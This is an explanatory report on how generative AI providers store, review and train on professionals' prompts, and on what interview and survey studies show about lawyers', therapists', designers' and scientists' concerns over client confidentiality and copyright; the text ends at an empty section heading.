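# Client Confidentiality and Copyright Concerns Among Professionals Who Use Generative AI

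## What happens to a prompt, and what professionals owe their clients

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound in response to a request. Lawyers use it to summarise case files, therapists to draft session notes, developers to repair code, and journalists to search interview transcripts. Much of the material these professionals enter is client data, meaning information they hold because of work for someone else, such as a client, patient, source or customer. This raises confidentiality concerns because the material goes to another company. Copyright is a separate concern because the companies that build these systems trained them on other people's work, and the output may copy that work or belong to nobody.

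A furniture maker asks a management consultant for advice on a supply contract. The consultant copies the whole contract into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. The prompt is everything the consultant sends, including any uploaded files, so here it is the contract and the request. The summary is the output, and the company that runs the chatbot is the provider. The type of account the consultant uses largely determines what the provider may do with the contract.

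A consumer account is a free or individually paid account under the provider's standard public terms. A business account falls under an organisation's contract, usually with stricter terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Anthropic's Claude Pro and Max are consumer accounts, even though they are paid. OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, it covers products including ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a provider's models. All such terms change often. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, for example, lists two sets of changes for consumers in the first seven months of 2026.

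### From the paste to the deletion

The text first travels to the provider's servers. OpenAI (2026) promises business customers encryption in transit and in storage, and Anthropic promises consumers the same. Encryption protects the text from someone who intercepts it or steals a disk, but not from the provider, whose model has to work on readable text. Other companies may also hold the text, since OpenAI stores consumer content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. Eligible business customers can choose the region where their content is stored, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

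Consumer and business accounts differ less than one might expect in how long the provider keeps prompts and outputs. A ChatGPT chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), an administrator guide last updated on 29 May 2026, states that OpenAI also keeps business customers' chats indefinitely by default. Anthropic sets out its retention periods in two undated help pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses.

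| Account | If nobody deletes the chat | After the user deletes it | What can last longer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | OpenAI keeps it | Deletion within 30 days | Chats under a legal or security obligation; de-identified copies | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI keeps it, unless the workspace owner sets a limit of 90 days or more | Deletion within 30 days | Chats under a legal or security obligation | OpenAI |
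| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Anthropic keeps it | Deletion within 30 days | De-identified training copies, up to 5 years; chats flagged for breaking the usage rules, up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Claude for Work | Anthropic keeps it | Deletion within 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Anthropic API | Automatic deletion within 30 days | Not applicable | Flagged prompts and outputs, up to 2 years | Anthropic |

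If the consultant uploads the contract as a file instead of pasting it, ChatGPT can save the file separately, and OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not delete that copy. If the consultant clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude, Anthropic treats the click as feedback and keeps the associated data for five years.

The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs. OpenAI offers it to qualifying organisations that use the API. Anthropic also offers it, but its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, requires organisations with this arrangement to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use Claude Mythos 5 or models of similar ability. Anthropic's reason is that some kinds of misuse only show up across many requests. A firm that promised its clients "our AI provider stores nothing"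 may therefore have to choose between keeping that promise and using the strongest models.

People may read the text while it is stored. OpenAI's help page lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may read content from consumer accounts: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. The page also asks users to "not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which would apply to a client's confidential contract. Anthropic's employees cannot open consumer chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and for enforcing its usage rules.

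Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* explains that if the user allows training, Anthropic removes the chat's link to the user's identity before anyone reviews it. This protects the consultant, but the furniture maker's name is in the text itself, where Anthropic relies on tools that filter or obscure sensitive details.

OpenAI's 2025 services agreement for business customers treats their prompts and outputs as confidential information, which OpenAI may share only with people who need it and have accepted confidentiality duties of their own. The clause may differ in the 2026 version, so anyone relying on it would need to check. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern consumer accounts outside Europe, contain no confidentiality clause. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an audit record that lets business customers see each time Anthropic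 staff view their organisation's content.

With a business account, the employer's administrators can also open members' chats. If someone signs up for a consumer account with a work e-mail address, OpenAI may, after giving notice, move the account and its old chats into the employer's workspace. This could expose an employee's unapproved use, meaning the use of AI for work without the employer's knowledge or permission.

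Training is the step that draws most of the attention, and it is where the two kinds of account differ most clearly. Training adjusts a model using text, and some of that text may persist in a system that serves everyone. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, allows the company to train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, though "temporary" chats are exempt. Anthropic introduced similar terms in autumn 2025 and presents them as a choice to allow training. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Sydney Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since users previously had to enable training.

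Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still use conversations for model improvement if its systems flag them for safety review or the user reports them, according to the privacy policy as ConductAtlas quotes it. Opting out also applies only to future training runs, so Anthropic does not remove text from runs already under way or from finished models. By contrast, under OpenAI's 2025 agreement for business accounts, OpenAI may not use customer content to develop its services unless the customer explicitly agrees.

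Storage is probably a bigger concern for the consultant than training. Turning training off leaves the contract in storage, where anyone with legal power over the provider can try to obtain it. Under its US policy, OpenAI may share consumers' personal data with authorities or other third parties to meet a legal obligation, and on several looser grounds, such as protecting itself against liability. The policy's section on sharing contains no promise to warn the user first. In its 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI does undertake to make reasonable efforts to notify them before handing over confidential information, where the law permits. That notice goes to the account holder, so the furniture maker hears of it only if the consultant passes it on.

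A legal demand can override deletion settings. In 2025 The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained a court order that made OpenAI preserve chats, including those users had deleted. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gives the company's side of the dispute in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). He lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as affected, along with API customers who lacked zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. A small consultancy on the Team plan therefore fell under the order despite having a business account. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI stated in an October update that it still held a limited set of user data from April to September. Zero data retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

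### Three duties, and privilege

Whether the consultant did anything wrong is a separate matter from what the provider does. Three kinds of duty may apply to the same contract, and people often confuse them.

Professional confidentiality is a duty set by a profession's rules. Lawyers, doctors and therapists owe it to their clients or patients, and it typically covers nearly everything they learn through their work, whether or not the information is valuable or names anyone. A regulator can discipline a member who breaches it. Journalists owe their sources a similar duty, mostly as a matter of ethics. Consultants, designers and developers usually have no such code, and their duties of secrecy come from elsewhere.

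Data protection law protects people's personal data, whoever the client is. This includes, for example, the name and phone number of the supplier's site manager in an annex to the contract. The leading example of such a law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (Herbold, Valerius and colleagues, 2024) describes two GDPR principles that matter here: people should be able to know who is processing their data and how, and whoever collects data for one purpose may not freely use it for another.

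Responsibility for personal data depends on the type of account. In the data processing addendum for business customers, in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) describes itself as a processor, a company that handles personal data on the customer's instructions. The customer must guarantee that it holds any consents the law requires. For consumer accounts, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives the company's own "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training. The site manager has no training setting to switch off because they have no account in this example.

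Health data is often subject to separate rules. A therapist in the United States may fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The 2025 agreement also forbids customers to put protected health information into OpenAI's business services unless they have first signed a healthcare addendum with the company.

A contractual duty of secrecy covers whatever the parties agreed. A non-disclosure agreement commonly forbids passing the other side's information to any third party without permission, and whether an AI provider counts as a forbidden third party depends on the wording. Trade secret law often supplements such agreements. It protects commercially valuable information, such as the furniture maker's purchase prices, only as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Carelessly pasting that information into an AI tool could therefore weaken its trade secret protection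 as well as breach the agreement.

A step that meets one of the consultant's duties can leave another unmet. Redaction, which means removing or replacing identifying or secret details before sending a prompt, might take out every name and satisfy data protection law but leave in the price list. The furniture maker might consent to the use of AI, but it cannot consent for the supplier, whose prices are in the same document and who may have its own confidentiality clause. Switching off training solves neither problem, because the text still goes to another company. OpenAI leaves the responsibility with the user, who must guarantee under both its consumer terms and its 2025 business agreement that they hold all the rights and permissions needed to submit the material.

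Privilege, the legal rule that shields certain lawyer-client communications from being demanded as evidence, is narrower than any of the three duties. A client can lose it by sharing those communications with outsiders. Courts have begun to rule on how putting such material into an AI system affects privilege.

### Four copyright questions

Copyright gives the owner of an original work control over copying it. Generative AI raises at least four copyright questions, and answering one settles little about the others, though professionals tend to speak of them as a single "copyright problem."

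One question is whether the provider had, or needed, permission to train its model on protected work, which it did before the consultant typed anything. Herbold and colleagues describe the main legal arguments. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without consent, and in the European Union they rely on exceptions for data mining. An illustrator who objects to AI because "it was built on stolen art" is usually taking a position on this question.

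Users may themselves infringe copyright by uploading someone else's work. A law firm may hold copyright in the wording of the furniture maker's contract. A designer who asks an AI system to extend the background of a photograph is sending the photographer's work to a provider, and a licence to print the picture in a brochure may or may not cover that use.

An output may copy protected work because the user pasted the work in, or through memorisation, where a model stores training material closely enough to reproduce it. The European exceptions cover only training, as Herbold and colleagues note, so a lawfully trained model could still produce an infringing copy. Responsibility for third-party claims also depends on the account. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, OpenAI covers API customers against third-party claims that an output infringes, with exceptions, for instance where the customer should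 have known of the infringement or had switched off a filter. Under the consumer terms, a business agrees to cover OpenAI against third-party claims arising from the business's use.

OpenAI gives the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. The words "if any" matter because a provider can only hand over rights that exist, and copyright law generally requires a human author. OpenAI also says that other users may receive similar output. A designer who sells a client exclusive rights in an AI-generated logo needs to know whether those rights exist.

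## What professionals say in interviews about client confidentiality

Researchers have asked lawyers, therapists, product managers and others how they handle client data when they use generative AI. The groups are mostly small and the participants volunteered, so the answers are better evidence of how professionals reason than of how common that reasoning is.

### Public defenders and the "closed universe"

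Public defenders in the United States represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. Some carry hundreds of cases, and the files can include recorded jail calls, medical records and hours of police video. They have good reason to want AI's help with this workload, but also to keep the contents of these files away from it. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of this work. The current version of the study, from Princeton University, covers 14 interviews between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixteen participants were current or former public defenders, six of whom teach or taught law, and one was an investigator. Participants discussed realistic cases, such as a traffic stop that ends in a drug charge, and then answered open questions about their work and about AI.

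All 17 participants had some experience with AI tools, but ten (59%) said they had not used AI professionally. Confidentiality was the foremost concern for every participant. Nine also called the output unhelpful or unreliable, and some pointed to cost or office rules, so the 59% does not measure how many people confidentiality alone deterred.

Participants said they would never enter details that identify a client unless their office had formally approved the AI system or it had passed a rigorous confidentiality review. One federal defender's office told staff to avoid AI outside Lexis and Westlaw, the two big legal research databases. Other offices had no formal rules and gave only general warnings. Private lawyers who take on public defence cases part-time are not covered by any office policy.

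Many interviewees wanted a tool that keeps everything in-house. One court-appointed lawyer, who called this a "closed universe", was frustrated that the tool would work better with as much information as possible but confidentiality prevents the lawyer from supplying it. A state defender objected that in most products the data has to go "off site" to somebody else's servers. Another participant had heard of law firms buying "closed versions of ChatGPT".

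These people may not mean the same thing by "closed". A closed version of ChatGPT is probably a business account, which still sends the text to the provider, but under a stricter contract. The state defender did not want the text sent anywhere. Cheong and colleagues are sceptical of contractual protections. A legal technology company may promise encryption and no retention while relying on a model hosted by Microsoft or OpenAI, and defender offices have no public benchmark for testing such promises. The researchers would prefer offices to run open models, such as Gemma 4 or Qwen3.5, on their own computers, and argue that sorting and summarising evidence does not require the most advanced systems.

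Approval seems to have been enough for some defenders. Three state defenders, including the one who wished the data could stay on site, said their offices already use commercial AI tools to review evidence.

Defence teams cannot put some material into AI systems even with their office's approval. The investigator and a federal defender said that prosecutors hand over certain evidence unredacted, such as bank records or warrants that identify confidential informants, only if the defence agrees not to share it outside the office or submit it to AI systems. These agreements rule out even AI transcription, as do the protective orders that some courts now issue with AI in mind. The agreements' wording would also seem to exclude a model running on the office's own laptop. The client's consent does not lift the restriction, because the secrets belong to informants and other third parties.

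The restriction hinders defenders because it covers the task they most wanted help with. Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence, and they asked most often for transcripts and summaries. One described prosecutors turning over 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of them unrelated to the crime.

Defenders also distinguished between kinds of legal text. A retired law professor called defence strategy some of the most privileged information a lawyer has and would not want to put it all into ChatGPT, but recommended using ChatGPT to make a motion or brief clearer and shorter. These positions are compatible if the motion will soon be public, though a draft can also reveal strategy.

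The researchers wrote directly to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied, partly because Princeton does not allow payments to government employees. Only one federal office arranged interviews. Law professors were especially responsive, so the sample probably leans towards people with time to reflect on AI and away from those with the heaviest caseloads. However, five of the six professors supervise students who work in defender offices.

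### Writing a note and recording a session

Therapists would most like AI to take over their paperwork, but that paperwork records the most private things their clients say. For *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Australian mental health practitioners in mid-2024 and asked them to pick the three most useful functions from a list of 11. Fifteen picked case notes. One participant, aged 29, said it would be "awesome" to dump verbatim session notes into a chatbot and get back a succinct summary. The same participant named privacy as the main concern and asked how therapists who used a chatbot for notes could keep client information confidential.

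A much larger group has since commented on this tension. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analysed remarks from an online survey of mental health professionals that ran from 13 January to 30 March 2026. Of 766 respondents, 354 from 25 countries wrote something substantive in an optional box for one or two brief comments, about 16,000 words in all. Unlike in an interview, nobody could ask them follow-up questions. The box did not ask about confidentiality, but data protection and confidentiality were the practical concerns that respondents raised most often. Earlier questions in the survey may have put the subject in their minds.

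Several respondents accepted AI for tasks that need no identifying details, such as making a worksheet for a client or drafting a message. Some also used it to think through a case with carefully anonymised material. Many saw a far more serious step in recording sessions with ambient scribes, software that transcribes a session and drafts the clinical note. They thought this required the client's explicit consent and firm institutional rules.

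The main difference between typing a prompt and recording a session is probably that the therapist chooses what goes into a prompt. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 psychotherapists in the United States between January and May 2025 for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. Some drafted notes from prompts as bare as "therapy note, client struggling in marriage", which could describe many people. A recording captures the client's voice, the names of partners and colleagues, and things the therapist would never have written down.

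Clinicians have long protected patients by leaving things out of the record. *Pursuit of Digital Innovation in Psychiatric Data Handling Practices in Ireland* describes clinicians who keep two versions of their notes, an official one for the institution and a private one for highly confidential information. When the researchers suggested recording sessions instead, they were told that this would make the data many times more sensitive.

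Several people who commented in the survey by Blease and colleagues valued scribes for letting them attend to the client instead of taking notes, and some experienced practitioners thought therapy improved as a result. But several had limited or stopped their use of scribes because of data protection. Their decision to cut back on or give up a tool they found useful is stronger evidence of a real worry than unease about a tool they had never tried.

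Other professionals kept using AI and relied on consent and control. One therapist in the study by Kuang and colleagues asks for the client's consent, records the session, has the software write a note from the transcript, edits the note and adds it to the health record. The researchers describe a "hand on the wheel" rule, under which therapists trust AI as long as they can steer it with their prompts, review what it writes, and delete or redact the result. These steps mostly control the output. Deleting a sentence from the finished note doesn't change the recording, and how long the provider keeps the recording depends on the provider's retention terms.

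*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed views from interviews with 12 clinicians in mid-2025. They said AI saved time and helped them concentrate during sessions, but they worried about privacy, data security, whether clients would accept it, and workplace rules that varied between employers. The researchers recruited the clinicians through their own professional networks and already knew some of them, so the group may share a local outlook.

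The comments collected by Blease and colleagues have their own bias. The people who wrote them had a median age of 51, compared with 44 for those who left the box empty, and 345 of the 354 commenters worked in high-income countries. But commenters were no more or less likely to have used AI in their practice, so the comments do not come mainly from people who avoid it.

### Whose secret it is

Other lawyers were much less hesitant than the public defenders. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals in several countries, including in-house lawyers, law firm associates and academics, for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*. Twenty used commercial AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The interviewees still named confidentiality and privacy among the top risks, but some of their fears were commercial. One pointed out that a leak could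 expose negotiation patterns and internal thinking as well as documents. If the other side learns where a client usually gives way, the harm could extend beyond a single contract, and removing the client's name from each document may not prevent it.

Product managers, who decide what a company's product should do next, mostly handle information that belongs to their employer. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Yun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 16 product managers tried Yodeai, a prototype that summarises customer interviews and reviews. Participants hesitated to use it at work without company approval, and one stressed the confidentiality of the company's source content. Some were more willing to trust tools connected to established companies such as Slack or OpenAI. Their employer can resolve most of these concerns by approving a tool, whereas a public defender's office that approves one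 still cannot waive a client's rights or a prosecutor's conditions.

Researchers who interview people have usually promised them anonymity. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 17 researchers each interview a member of the team, who played the interviewee. A second team member slipped in follow-up questions that the AI model GPT-4o had written. The team revealed the source of those questions only afterwards, then asked the participants about the ethics. One participant worried about AI that listens in public places, because the interviewer can't control what it captures. Therapists could have the same worry about an AI scribe when a client talks about other people.

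This participant also saw a dilemma in telling interviewees that AI was involved. Participants thought telling them was ethically necessary, but interviewees could then stop trusting the interviewer, and people with very private experiences often agree to talk only because they expect to stay anonymous.

Two of the 17 participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that uploading interview data to an outside AI platform would break institutional rules. Such rules evidently vary or allow exceptions. Johnson and colleagues transcribed their interviews with clinicians using Otter.ai, a commercial transcription service, and Goldie and colleagues used a similar AI product called Notta. Both teams had approval from a university ethics committee and their participants' informed consent. Ten of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were novices, who may know the rules better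 than they know how to get permission.

Unlike their sighted peers, blind professionals who avoid AI may have to ask a colleague or remote assistant to read an inaccessible document aloud, which also discloses its contents. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The interviews mostly concerned participants' own privacy, but several participants worked in finance, education or social services and handled other people's documents. One had used generative AI in jobs that involved reviewing documents to decide whether people qualified for benefits.

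### Withholding, redacting, approval and asking first

People in these studies described four main precautions, and each leaves a different person to judge the risk.

Withholding sensitive material from the tool is the simplest precaution, and it doesn't rely on the provider's promises. It is also the most limiting precaution when the sensitive material is the work itself, as the defenders found with restricted evidence. Professionals give up little when they can separate the sensitive parts of a job from the rest. One blind participant kept student documents and grades out of Google's Gemini but used AI to write training materials.

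Redaction allows people to use a general-purpose tool on sensitive work. One of the lawyers Swoopes and colleagues interviewed writes a document first, removes personal identifiers, and only then asks ChatGPT or Copilot to put it into the required format. Two product managers also used ChatGPT with redacted information. The professional alone decides which details would identify the client, and the redaction tests covered in a later section suggest that this judgement is hard.

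Professionals who use only approved tools let their employer or IT department judge which tools are safe. Four product managers said they used only tools their company had approved, and four relied on a company chatbot. The lawyers' conditions were more specific. Several wanted client data to be stored in a compliant jurisdiction and not used to train models, and one described formal vetting by an IT department.

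AI products change faster than companies can review them for approval. Yun and colleagues give this as a reason why many product managers use ChatGPT with redacted information. They list one participant both among those who use only approved tools and among those who remove details before using ChatGPT. That participant's company may have approved ChatGPT, or the participant may have thought that redaction made approval unnecessary, in which case an employer might well consider the use unapproved.

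Professionals can ask a supervisor case by case. A blind participant who works in finance happily used an image-recognition app to read currency and simple documents, but would check with the boss before using it on a confidential work document, because an employer may have its own policy. Asking takes little effort if there is a boss who knows the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that blind professionals often lacked both formal guidance and vetted tools and had to decide for themselves, even about confidential disability paperwork. A therapist in private practice may have nobody to ask. Several respondents in the psychotherapy survey wanted their professional associations to explain how the law applies to their work, as some bar associations have begun to do for lawyers.

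### People who were not worried, and what nobody saw

A few participants reported no particular worry. One of the 22 legal professionals, a self-described fan of AI, had no added concerns about using it. This person also worked with a custom-built AI tool, which may partly explain the lack of concern.

A blind participant who had used AI to review lesson documents was not concerned about privacy because the documents were old and belonged to somebody else. Their age may be a fair reason, depending on what is in them, but somebody else's ownership is a poor one because it is what creates the duty of confidentiality.

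These studies rely almost entirely on what people say about themselves, and professionals who could face discipline for a breach have a reason to describe themselves as careful. The tasks in which researchers watched people work with AI involved no confidential information. The product managers analysed public app reviews and YouTube interviews, and the researchers taking part in the interviewing study questioned an actor. None of the teams reports checking what participants had typed into AI tools at work.

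Some evidence suggests that professionals leave things out when they describe how they use AI. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, around four in ten clinicians reported using generative AI for treatment planning and around three in ten for help with supervision, meaning advice on their own clinical work. Both uses can involve details of a real case. Respondents rarely mentioned either in their comments, and the researchers suggest that these uses may feel professionally borderline and harder to admit openly. The survey was anonymous, so people may hold back more in face-to-face interviews.

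The court-appointed lawyer who wanted a "closed universe" also told Cheong and colleagues that ChatGPT helps to keep letters and emails to clients free of legal jargon. This is consistent with the lawyer's other statements if the lawyer removes the client's details before entering the text, but only the prompts would show whether that happens.

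## What professionals say about copyright, credit and ownership

*Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023) reports a survey of 23 creative professionals, most of them from software-oriented fields, who answered open-ended questions in late 2022. Many established artists were already objecting to AI companies' use of their work, but only one respondent directly raised the issue, calling it "AI stealing other people's work without credit". The survey included a question about whether respondents worried about AI replacing their work but none that mentioned copyright, so the others' silence is only weak evidence that they didn't care.

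By mid-2023, copyright, credit and ownership came up often. For *User Experience Design Professionals' Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 designers of apps and websites in Europe and the United States and asked them about ethics and ownership. The designers talked about crediting artists, plagiarised portfolios and who owns a design made with AI. Later studies are more concrete, covering what people want in return for their work, what employers and clients allow, and why some professionals refuse to use the tools.

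Professionals describe four worries: being complicit in how providers built the tools, being liable for copying a stranger's work, selling a client rights that may not exist, and uploading work that belongs to someone else.

### Complicity

Some professionals object that providers trained their models on colleagues' work without asking. On this view, anyone who profits from such a tool shares in the wrong, even if every output is original. One artist tried the image generators NightCafe and Midjourney while they were in development, but stopped after learning that the tools used art without the artists' permission.

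That artist was one of 378 surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026). Of these artists, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. Both figures probably overstate the opposition among artists generally. The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited most participants through social media contacts, and the team acknowledges that a survey about AI's impact on the workplace may attract people with strong negative views. About two thirds of participants were LGBTQ+ and a quarter were disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, reports that transgender, non-binary and disabled people in the United States tend to view AI much more negatively than others do.

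Artists also have a reason to under-report their use of AI. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors will blacklist the artist.

Complicity is only one of several reasons for avoiding AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write code, mostly at American universities. Those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had given up on them, could explain why, and 210 did. Of these, 45 raised ethical concerns, and the same number feared that AI would stop them from developing their own skills. But 25 answers concerned the environment and 24 concerned the practices of AI companies. Some respondents said that training "is basically theft" or that it "regularly breaks copyright", but the researchers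 did not count such remarks separately. If they fall under company practices, copyright accounts for at most about one in nine of these nonusers' answers.

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what creative workers want. The team interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers for about an hour each, and recruited them through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. The interviews covered consent, credit and compensation, which creative workers often demand from AI companies.

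Almost all the professionals wanted to be asked before anyone trained a model on their work, and all wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary was payment enough while they stayed with the company, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. The few who saw no need for consent were employees who said their company owned what they made. One programmer thought staff had no real power to refuse.

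Several interviewees were more protective of personal projects than of paid work. For some, permission also depended on how good the tools were. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with training on his code while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from it to threaten his job prospects. People who reason this way object to training partly because they don't want to compete with the tools, and a one-off consent form would not resolve that objection.

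### The reply that training is ordinary learning

A common defence of using artists' work without consent is that artists have always learned from other people's work without asking permission, and that a model does much the same. Two respondents in the survey by Inie and colleagues made similar comparisons, but they were discussing whether computers can be creative, not defending this use of artists' work. One suggested that humans are also "trained on" a lot of data, and the other compared the brain to a computer that mixes its inputs.

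AI practitioners are more likely than the general public to say companies should be allowed to train on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public, though 64% of practitioners were opposed. The supporters may not all hold the learning view, as another argument is that requiring permission would put companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries with looser copyright law.

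The comparison between AI training and human learning works well for style. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or styles, as *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, so neither a student nor a model infringes merely by imitating someone's style. The comparison works less well for how providers obtain and copy material. Training usually involves copying whole works into a dataset, which is why developers rely on fair use or other exceptions. Commenters told the US Copyright Office that training datasets commonly include pirated works, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). If an illustrator learned to draw from pirated books, the learning would not excuse the piracy. A model can also compete on a much larger scale than an art student, because it can serve millions of customers.

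One difficulty with the complicity argument is that professionals often can't tell whose work is in a model. In a survey for a UK government impact assessment, 22% of artists reported that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. UK law does not require developers to publish what they trained on. Another difficulty is that the person who made a work may not be the one entitled to give permission, as the employed programmers pointed out.

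A few artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues treated text models differently from image models and used ChatGPT for side tasks, such as finding marketing keywords. This is selective if their objection is to training without consent, because writers have the same complaint about ChatGPT that illustrators have about Midjourney.

One subscription makes almost no difference to a provider, but people may still have reason to refuse it, just as they can refuse to buy stolen goods without believing that this will stop the thief. The main dispute is whether the comparison with theft is fair. It seems fairest where a provider used pirated copies, and least fair where creators agreed to the use of their work.

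### Copying a stranger

Software developers worry about copying because their code goes into products. In early 2024, Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft for *What Needs Attention?* and asked what risks or bad outcomes they had met when using AI at work. One guessed that they "could be sued by a copyright holder" over some of their code. Another warned that a model trained on open-source code might reproduce exact snippets of it, which makes the output hard to use even when it works. Open-source licences often set conditions on reuse, such as crediting the author.

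These developers feared something that might happen, and none of the quoted comments mentions an actual claim. The fear has some basis, since *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* treats memorisation as a practical risk. The comments don't show how common the fear is, but a survey of 574 developers in the next section addresses that more directly.

Most of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed said that the company, publisher or platform they worked with had no strategy on generative AI. Larger organisations were more likely to have formal or informal rules. Some told staff not to use AI for production code or final designs but allowed it for drafts. One writer had recently written a chapter for a publisher who never mentioned AI. Another had submitted work to a magazine that banned AI material outright, and thought that small, volunteer-run magazines do this because they lack the time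 for a subtler policy.

Clients sometimes set the rules on AI use. Freelancers told Jiang and colleagues that clients discouraged AI because of concerns about copyright, quality and reputation, and one designer also mentioned data protection and non-disclosure agreements. An illustrator found that publishers strictly enforced their opposition to AI but advertisers were less concerned.

Designers who don't use image generators may still deliver AI-generated material. One graphic designer complained that a paid image library was full of AI pictures passing as human work, and a 3D artist had to build on AI images that clients supplied. Avoiding AI themselves gives designers little protection if one of these images copies someone else's work.

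### Selling rights that may not exist

A client who commissions a logo usually expects to own it and to be able to stop others from using it. A freelance writer told Kyi and colleagues that once someone has paid for a piece, it feels like theirs. But the client can only acquire rights that the writer had to sell, and with AI output there may be none. *Generative AI in Depth* (2025) illustrates the problem with the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author could not claim copyright in its AI-made images.

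The designers whom Li and colleagues interviewed disagreed about ownership. One regarded AI as a tool like Figma, a design program, and thought that whoever writes the prompts, refines the results and oversees the process should own the work. Another would credit AI the way researchers cite their sources. A third saw ownership as collective, with AI among the contributors. *Mapping E-textiles Design Pain Points and Generative AI Opportunities* (2026) reports on workshops about fabrics with built-in electronics, where participants in Winchester asked where originality begins when a design emerges from a long exchange with a model.

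Most of these comments are about who deserves to own the work, but a contract depends on who legally owns it, which a later section covers. Seeing AI as a mere tool is probably the riskiest view for a freelancer, who may in good faith promise exclusive rights they don't have.

### Uploading someone else's work

A peer reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot is using work that its authors shared in confidence. Talakoob (2026), in the position paper *Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design*, argues that considering only the quality of the AI's feedback isn't enough, because the authors may never have agreed to let a commercial system process their work. The paper offers no data on how often this happens.

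Researchers disagree about what they can safely share with a chatbot. In 2024, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) surveyed 66 employees of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and interviewed 22 of them for *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*. The interviewees did not think it was safe to put classified or personal data into commercial chatbots, but they were divided over their own unpublished research. One scientist would never paste in portions of code to ask why it failed, while many others routinely shared snippets. Another withheld proprietary work but saw no problem with sharing the rest, since it would soon be published anyway.

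That reasoning is sensible for someone's own work, although co-authors may want a say. It does not apply to a reviewer, who has no right to decide when to disclose another team's ideas. Several Argonne employees also wondered whether pasting a draft into a commercial chatbot might count as publishing it under the laboratory's rules on releasing research.

The laboratory's own chatbot, Argo, eased these concerns because it did not store prompts or share them with OpenAI. But during the study it offered only GPT-3.5, an older model, and one safety manager said that staff would naturally be drawn to more capable outside tools.

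Designers can face the same problem with software they have used for years. One illustrator "dropped Adobe entirely" for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work. Another had not updated Photoshop in a long time and kept having to turn off new features.

### What each precaution covers

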